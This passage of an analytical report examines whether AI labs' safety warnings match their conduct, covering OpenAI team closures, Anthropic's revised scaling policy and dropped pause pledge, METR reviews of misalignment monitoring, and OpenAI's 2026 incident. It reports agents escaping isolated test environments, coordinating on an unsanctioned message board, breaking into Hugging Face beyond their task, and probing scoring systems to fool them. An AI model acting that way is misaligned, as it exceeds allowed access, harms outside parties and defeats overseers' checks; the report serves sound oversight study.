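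The best-known change came in May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which it had promised a fifth of its compute. That October, Miles Brundage resigned as leader of AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and OpenAI then closed the team. Brundage said OpenAI's new chief economist would take over some of the work. He did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

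OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams, and that its job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it Superalignment's successor, which probably overstates the loss, because Superalignment's job was to work out how to control superintelligent systems.

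Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. This is weak evidence about what OpenAI does, because a company can easily add or delete a word in its mission statement.

The changes of July 2026 matter more because they affected the people who test and align OpenAI's strongest models. When Heidecke left, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that safety staff who report to a research leader have less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

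Chen and the critics may each be right about a different part of the job. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can catch problems while they are still easy to fix. Holding back a finished model is harder because she has to disappoint those same colleagues, and her boss may share their deadline. Glaese's background is somewhat reassuring because she was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo. But OpenAI has not disclosed how often its safety staff have delayed a launch, under either the new arrangement or the old one.

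Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said the company had strong leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

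Both sides largely agree that senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the risks together. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself, for example, may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. Jain could presumably combine the findings, but it is unclear whether she has the staff and authority to act on them. The timing was poor in any case, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

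By mid-August OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, its former mission alignment leader and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists these exits alongside those of the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. One source told Axios that, in the wider departures, OpenAI was removing underperforming leaders and should have done so sooner. Because so many other executives left at the same time, the safety exits alone can't show that OpenAI was turning against safety.

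### When a team disappears

Closing a safety team can leave the amount of safety work unchanged or cut it sharply. Suppose a lab dissolves a team of 40. Ten people resign and 30 move to product teams, where each spends half the week on their old safety work. The lab can truthfully say that it dismissed nobody and that 30 people still work on safety, but the total safety work has fallen from the equivalent of 40 full-time jobs to 15.

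Something similar may have happened after Superalignment, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the proportions. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The drop he reported, from 30 to 16, is better evidence than the team's closure because he counted people rather than teams. But it doesn't show how many safety researchers OpenAI hired after he left.

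Some of those who left kept working on safety elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both joined Anthropic. Moves like these reduce OpenAI's safety staff but not the industry's, so the two firms may differ more in safety staffing than their leaders do in their beliefs.

OpenAI could answer most of this question with two dated staff lists, one from before and one from after each reorganisation, showing each person's main job and the share of time spent on catastrophic risk. Outsiders could find a partial answer in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes staff data and a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. The archive can show whether a lab is advertising for more safety researchers, and whether it is advertising for capability researchers faster, but not who quit or whether the lab filled the posts. To judge standing, outsiders would also need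 a record of when safety staff objected to a launch and what happened next.

### What staff say

Without such records, most of what outsiders know about the standing of safety staff comes from people who were unhappy enough to talk. Leike wrote when he resigned in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about AGI risk. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026.

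Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the public argument in September. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He was building more capable models, so he is not a direct witness to how Anthropic treats its safety teams, but he was well placed to know what the builders think. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying they "earnestly believe it could kill us all". If he is right, Amodei's warnings reflect a belief common inside the company, and a lobbying strategy alone can't explain them.

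People who leave a lab or talk to reporters are not a random sample of its staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom think it is reckless. If one in ten of those 100 speaks to a journalist and one in a hundred of the others does, the journalist hears from ten alarmed employees and nine others. More than half of the journalist's sources would then be alarmed, compared with a tenth of the staff.

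But employees who hold shares have a reason to keep quiet before a stock market listing, so their silence doesn't prove that they are content.

Testimony from people who have stayed avoids part of this problem. Evan Hubinger still led alignment science at Anthropic when he publicly backed Coxon. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers putting pressure on their employers. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), other researchers said that the industry was racing ahead while safety measures lagged.

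The most serious claim is from November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, too many to dismiss easily as a few people with grudges. But "many" doesn't specify what share of employees hold this view, and the sources were familiar with the internal debates but may not have taken part in them.

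The report also doesn't establish whether the firms are ignoring their staff. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold back models they could sell, they are giving up revenue for safety. According to Mills, Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Political donations offer evidence of employees' views even when no one resigns or talks to a reporter. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees' donations aligned more with the political positions of Anthropic, a direct competitor, than with those of their own leadership. Donations cost money, so they are more informative than complaints. But donors are self-selected, and their choices reveal more about their views on regulation than about the standing of safety teams.

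Comparing firms by their number of resignations would be misleading. Most of the well-known resignations have been at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those firms also hired many people who worry about catastrophe. A firm with two or three safety staff can't lose many.

### Papers and automated researchers

Counts of published papers can't replace the missing headcounts because they cover only what firms choose to publish. If Kokotajlo was right about the "chilling effect" on research into AGI risk, OpenAI could have published fewer safety papers even with the same number of safety staff.

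Secrecy about capability research distorts the count in the opposite direction. If a lab's 50 safety researchers published 50 papers a year, and its 950 capability researchers also published 50 because the lab kept most of their work secret, safety would make up half of its papers but 5% of its researchers. The number of safety papers is therefore more useful than their share, mainly for tracking one firm over time while its publication policy stays the same. It isn't an independent check on the 2025 staff estimates, because they rely partly on published work.

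Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of how much safety research a firm does. In its survey answer, OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its projects. If AI agents can design and run experiments, 16 researchers in 2026 might do more than 30 did in early 2024.

Capability researchers also use agents, so automation won't necessarily raise safety's share of the work. As research becomes more automated, compute would be a better measure of effort than staff numbers, because it would include the agents' work on both safety and capabilities. Staff numbers would still matter, because a lab that relies on a possibly misaligned model to study misalignment needs people who can tell when the model is wrong.

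## Do published safety frameworks hold firms to their warnings?

Safety staff can delay a launch more easily if the company has already written down when it must wait. A safety framework should contain such rules, and a leader who has warned of catastrophe in general terms can use it to commit the company to something specific.

### How a framework works

Anthropic's framework received the highest grade of any in the AI Safety Index, though that was only a B−. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it the company names four dangers:

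- models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- models that can replace the few experts able to develop new ones
- sabotage by a misaligned AI system with wide access inside an organisation
- automation of research, above all AI research, that speeds up progress dramatically.

Anthropic's staff test the company's models and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, they make an argument about how much risk the models pose, rather than comparing a score with a pass mark. They don't set the tests in advance, because the company thinks nobody can yet specify which results would settle whether a model is dangerous.

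Most of the thresholds are also defined in words rather than numbers. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" an amateur make them, and two careful readers could disagree about what counts as significant.

The threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Progress at that rate would fit two years' gains into one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, models effectively scale up 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would scale them up 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

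For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The two lists are similar for known weapons but differ widely for automated research. For known weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers that block dangerous requests, restricts access and pays outsiders who find weaknesses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and a central log of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Its standard for the industry would require a developer to be able to protect its models from the most capable states and stop even its own chief executive from misusing them. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

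The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk is acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board. They need approval from both only if their decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway. So Amodei, who issues the warnings, also helps decide whether they apply to his own models. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, which makes it harder to publish a misleading version.

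Anthropic's policy doesn't automatically stop a model if the safeguards aren't ready. The company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", and it commits to a delay only in situations that depend on its competitors.

### How the frameworks compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks too. The table compares Anthropic's policy with what the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers had found at the other four firms by June 2026. The last column gives the firms' own survey answers about how far they had implemented their frameworks.

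| Developer | Grade | Thresholds | Outside audit of the framework | Who has the last word | Implemented? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B− | Mostly verbal, with numbers for automated research | Yearly check of procedures; full review of Risk Reports in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Substantially" |
| OpenAI | C+ | Not measurable enough | Unclear, though outsiders test its models extensively | Leadership, which can override the Safety Advisory Group | "In progress" |
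| Google DeepMind | C | Not measurable enough | Reviewers ask for an independent one | Unclear | "Fully" |
| Meta | C− | Not measurable enough | Reviewers ask for a mechanism | Unclear | "Substantially" |
| xAI | D | Not linked to release decisions | Unclear | Unclear | No answer |

Google DeepMind gave the most confident answer, but a company can fully implement a framework that leaves hard questions unanswered. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. OpenAI has a designated body, the Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power and to assess a model's risks before staff use it widely instead of afterwards.

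xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds don't commit the company to anything. The reviewers judge Meta's framework to be better than xAI's, even though Musk warns of annihilation and Meta's leader dismisses the danger.

Outsiders can scrutinize AI developers without waiting for a formal audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that developers use internally. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

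Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a full framework. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the controls they need. That argument is reasonable for a bank that wants a customer service agent, but not for somebody who downloads a model to make a weapon, because he will choose to have no controls.

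### What the law now requires

Meta may have a framework partly because the law requires one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

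The EU AI Act has a code of practice under which developers also write and publish frameworks. Firms choose whether to sign it, and the Future of Life Institute classes it as a voluntary commitment. The institute notes that the five firms published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that they were motivated by compliance at least as much as by fear of catastrophe.

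Voluntary frameworks also influenced AI law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes those like Anthropic's as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, when no such law existed, so that version is better evidence of its leaders' concern than a framework from 2026.

A firm's promises beyond its legal duties can still be informative. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that the legal document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. But that flexibility makes the voluntary policy hard to rely on, since Anthropic can drop anything in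 it that the law doesn't require.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's September 2023 safety framework defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Under the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The policy made no exception for cases in which rivals continued training.

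OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and sixteen companies made their pledge in Seoul the following May, with four more joining later. Anthropic then revised its own policy repeatedly. The main changes are these:

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Dropped some fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities |
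| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its level 3 security must stop, and activated level 3 safeguards the same month |
| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
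| July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research |

Some of the early changes were sensible. A fixed testing rule can go out of date within a year, and the trust's new powers strengthened the policy. But the changes of 2024 and 2025 gave Anthropic increasing discretion over a promise that was still nominally absolute.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the promise. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for stronger models might be impossible for one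 company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

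In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for everyone, issues regular Risk Reports, and has a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

The policy still has two commitments to delay, both for a model that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such a model, or are close to having one, can make a strong case that theirs is safe, and its own safeguards are worse.

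These conditions are very hard to meet. OpenAI and Google usually have comparable models, which makes a clear lead unlikely. For the other condition, suppose four rivals are close to the threshold and each independently has an 80% chance of having adequate safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A single rival without adequate safeguards releases Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic is also released if it doesn't know enough about what rivals are doing, which it expects to be common.

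### Other firms and the conditional offers

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the four firms, including Anthropic, made their restraint depend on what competitors do. The reviewers accuse the firms of changing the standards they had set for themselves, and ask Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. Axios points out that the institute is not a neutral judge, but Anthropic's own documents clearly show its retreat.

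While the firms were withdrawing promises to stop unilaterally, they began offering to stop if others did too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI within days of each other endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

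A firm that offers to pause if others do gets credit for being willing to stop, with no prospect of having to. The offer could still be sincere, but a firm that badly wanted others to accept would publish draft terms specifying which capability would trigger the pause and how to check compliance.

### Why did the pledges weaken?

The timing looks bad for Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei warned that real danger had come closer, and in February his company withdrew its promise to stop development in response to such danger. Anthropic, which says it introduced the level 3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", kept the promise while it was affordable and withdrew it before keeping it became expensive. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

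Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but not to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans. That is roughly what the cheap talk reading predicts.

But a company that was only talking could have left the pledge alone. The pledge impressed people and would have required nothing of the company until someone tested it. By withdrawing it publicly, Anthropic invited the headlines it got. Anthropic says it also rejected a quieter option, defining the safeguards for stronger models so loosely that it could always comply. Legal caution may explain part of this, since a written promise that a company expects to break is a liability, particularly in the year it sells shares. Even so, the openness is easier to explain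 if Anthropic's leaders thought they might actually face the choice.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, supports the collective action explanation. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He was leaving to join METR and had little reason to make excuses for the companies.

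Anthropic also says it knew in 2023 that a single company probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards, and that it hoped governments would step in by the time it needed those safeguards. The pledge therefore always depended on others more than its wording suggested, and outsiders who took it as a firm commitment learned less about Anthropic's intentions than they thought.

Competition explains quite well why a firm would not commit to pausing alone indefinitely, but it explains the other gaps badly. Neither clearer thresholds for weapons nor an outside review of every Risk Report would slow Anthropic down. At present, Anthropic must get a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic concludes both that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and that the public report leaves out important information. Google DeepMind could name someone with the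 power to halt a release, and would lose no time to rivals unless that person had to use it.

Competition does not rule out short delays either. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026. Anthropic could realistically have replaced the pledge it dropped with one to stop unilaterally for a few weeks after a model crosses a threshold, but its new commitments include no such pledge.

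### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, six weeks after it gave up the pause pledge, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners. The model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public.

Nobody has published a figure for what the delay cost Anthropic, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by a tenth, two months' delay cost about $540 million, as much as the company seems to have spent on safety compute in that half-year.

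The true loss could be far smaller, because Anthropic had more demand than computing power and used the chips that would have run Mythos to serve other paying customers. In that case, it lost only the premium it could have charged for a better model. By November the loss was smaller still, because Anthropic was selling the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2 and, with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2.

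Anthropic had a commercial reason to wait besides the publicity, because a company that sold a cheap hacking tool to the public could expect to be blamed for the break-ins that followed. A firm that didn't fear human extinction might have made the same decision. After June, the choice wasn't entirely Anthropic's. The US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

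Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, so it did not require the delay. The decision shows that the company will sometimes hold back a model without a written rule. This is encouraging about the company's leaders, but less encouraging about how useful frameworks are.

Amodei listed the delay among safety measures from the past year that he called very costly to Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

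The filters against biological weapons fit the warnings better, because they address a way AI could cause mass death. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to develop them. The filters are imperfect, though. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed at the time.

### What METR found

A framework built on written arguments needs somebody independent to check them. METR began with the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

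Checks before a release can be much less thorough. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June launch and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to judge this more confidently.

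In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

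METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

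This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, and deserves some credit for letting such a critical verdict appear without redactions.

The verdict will also become harder to justify as Anthropic makes its models more capable, because METR based it on their limited capabilities. METR found the evidence from monitoring and from the models' own tendencies weak, but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers will need such evidence once they can no longer argue from limited capabilities.

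The argument may stop holding soonest for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and described a speedup above two as plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

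With a margin that small, the wording of a threshold can decide the result. Anthropic had revised its automated research threshold on 8 July, a week before the date its August report covers. It clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. AI would have doubled the speed of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't show. This is a good reason, but Anthropic both writes the threshold and is approaching it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is a clarification or a convenient retreat.

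METR now has much more access to Anthropic than it used to. Since October, six of its staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A developer would have good reason to keep such details secret whether it was worried about a race or trying to win it.

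## What do firms do after a serious incident?

A safety framework sets out how a company will handle dangers it expects, while an incident shows how it responds to one it has failed to contain, when caution has immediate drawbacks. Incidents are therefore a rough natural test of leaders' warnings. If the warnings reflect how a firm weighs danger against speed, firms whose leaders warn of catastrophe should tell the public sooner and pause work for longer than other firms.

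Most of the evidence is about OpenAI. Its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and it then stopped some of its training twice within three months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant the agents to work separately, in isolated environments with no internet access, but they got out, broke into Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that was running with reduced safeguards and that the company never planned to release.

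METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found one another on an unsanctioned message board and 700 that joined the attack. Some continued even after noting in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond their task.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Whether that was fast depends on when you start counting.

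| Event | Date | Days before OpenAI's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent first reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 56 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal outage | 5 July | 16 |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 10 |
| Hugging Face reports the intrusion publicly | 16 July | 5 |
| An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | 19 July | 2 |
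| OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 20 July | 1 |

OpenAI told the public within a day of learning what had happened. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own role, and only until someone traced the attack.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The company says the leaders who handled the security incident it opened on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the security gaps they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

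OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem elsewhere in the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI paused staff access to it, built better monitoring and then restored limited access. The public learned of this only afterwards, so the pause is hard to dismiss as publicity, although stopping a small internal trial can't have cost much. OpenAI left those safeguards off in the July hacking tests to measure what the models could do without them.

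### What stopped and what continued

The word "pause" covers several different decisions. The table follows the August statement by OpenAI and later accounts of the September pause.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more limited way to execute code returned "fairly quickly", and other work resumed case by case |
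| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and much of the work on Astra | Astra work that met the new security standard |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models |

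OpenAI kept selling its existing models. In August, Altman still expected to ship new ones soon and said the slowdown would affect later releases, The Next Web reports. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the August measures as a slower pace of development, which is more accurate than calling them a halt.

Still, these were real sacrifices. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure in dollars or chips. The two dated pauses add up to 25 days. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays a lab by a little over three days, so a lab could move about seven points for the same 25-day delay.

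That comparison is loose, because OpenAI paused only part of its training, and the largest run waited longer than two weeks. But OpenAI accepted a delay of about this length when it had to, with rivals close behind, so competition had not made such a delay impossible before July.

### What METR could check

Within three days of OpenAI's first statement, outsiders were asking for much more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, as saying that the company should let others learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it". On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, published 91 pages of their own (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

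Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that nothing OpenAI removed mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The investigators and OpenAI gave different accounts of why the models broke in. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that they did it to get the answers to the test. METR found that they mainly seemed to be looking for how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. A company that thought its agents were after the answers might just hide the answers better. Agents that study and deceive whatever is checking them would be a harder problem.

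OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and METR's investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry or its planned repairs. It therefore provides strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about how OpenAI's managers behaved, which is the evidence needed to test whether executives' warnings predict safety investments. The investigators also acknowledge that their fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

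### The September pause and the November rules

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced the August changes, an agent in training reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later decided to pause other work on its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

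The public learned of the wider pause on 25 or 26 September. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September. If it stopped everything only when it disclosed those incidents, most of the work was paused for five or six days rather than eleven.

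That timing makes the September pause look more like a response to bad publicity. But the breach appears to have done little damage, so OpenAI could have fixed a single gap quietly. Instead, it stopped other training while it looked for more gaps, and said it expected to have to pause again.

The September incident is also evidence that the monitoring had improved. OpenAI's monitors caught the agent, and the company stopped its run the same day. In the Hugging Face case, 54 days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led to a full investigation. But as far as is known, the September agent was acting alone, so it may have been easier to catch.

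OpenAI then turned its emergency measures into standing practice. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 23 October, the company was training its strongest models offline and using other models to search for ways out of the training environment, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

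The rules it published on 18 November are stricter than anything it had in July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the main ones:

- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff use it, and another before the public does.
- OpenAI monitors everything its frontier research models do, and automatically pauses the work if one reaches the internet.
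- A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, output from frontier research models stops too.
- Employees can flag incidents for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements.

The automatic stop addresses the failure in late May, when a team noticed a problem but the right people didn't act. It takes the decision to stop away from a manager with a deadline, at least for the first few minutes.

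OpenAI also says it held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its standards. Two days before publishing the rules, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside it as outside assessors. Most of the August changes had lasted three months and become stricter, which is a better record than that of the 2023 compute pledge. But three months is a short time, and OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

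### How much did OpenAI choose?

OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* required some of the August measures. Once a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level for hacking, and it confirmed that Astra had in its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September.

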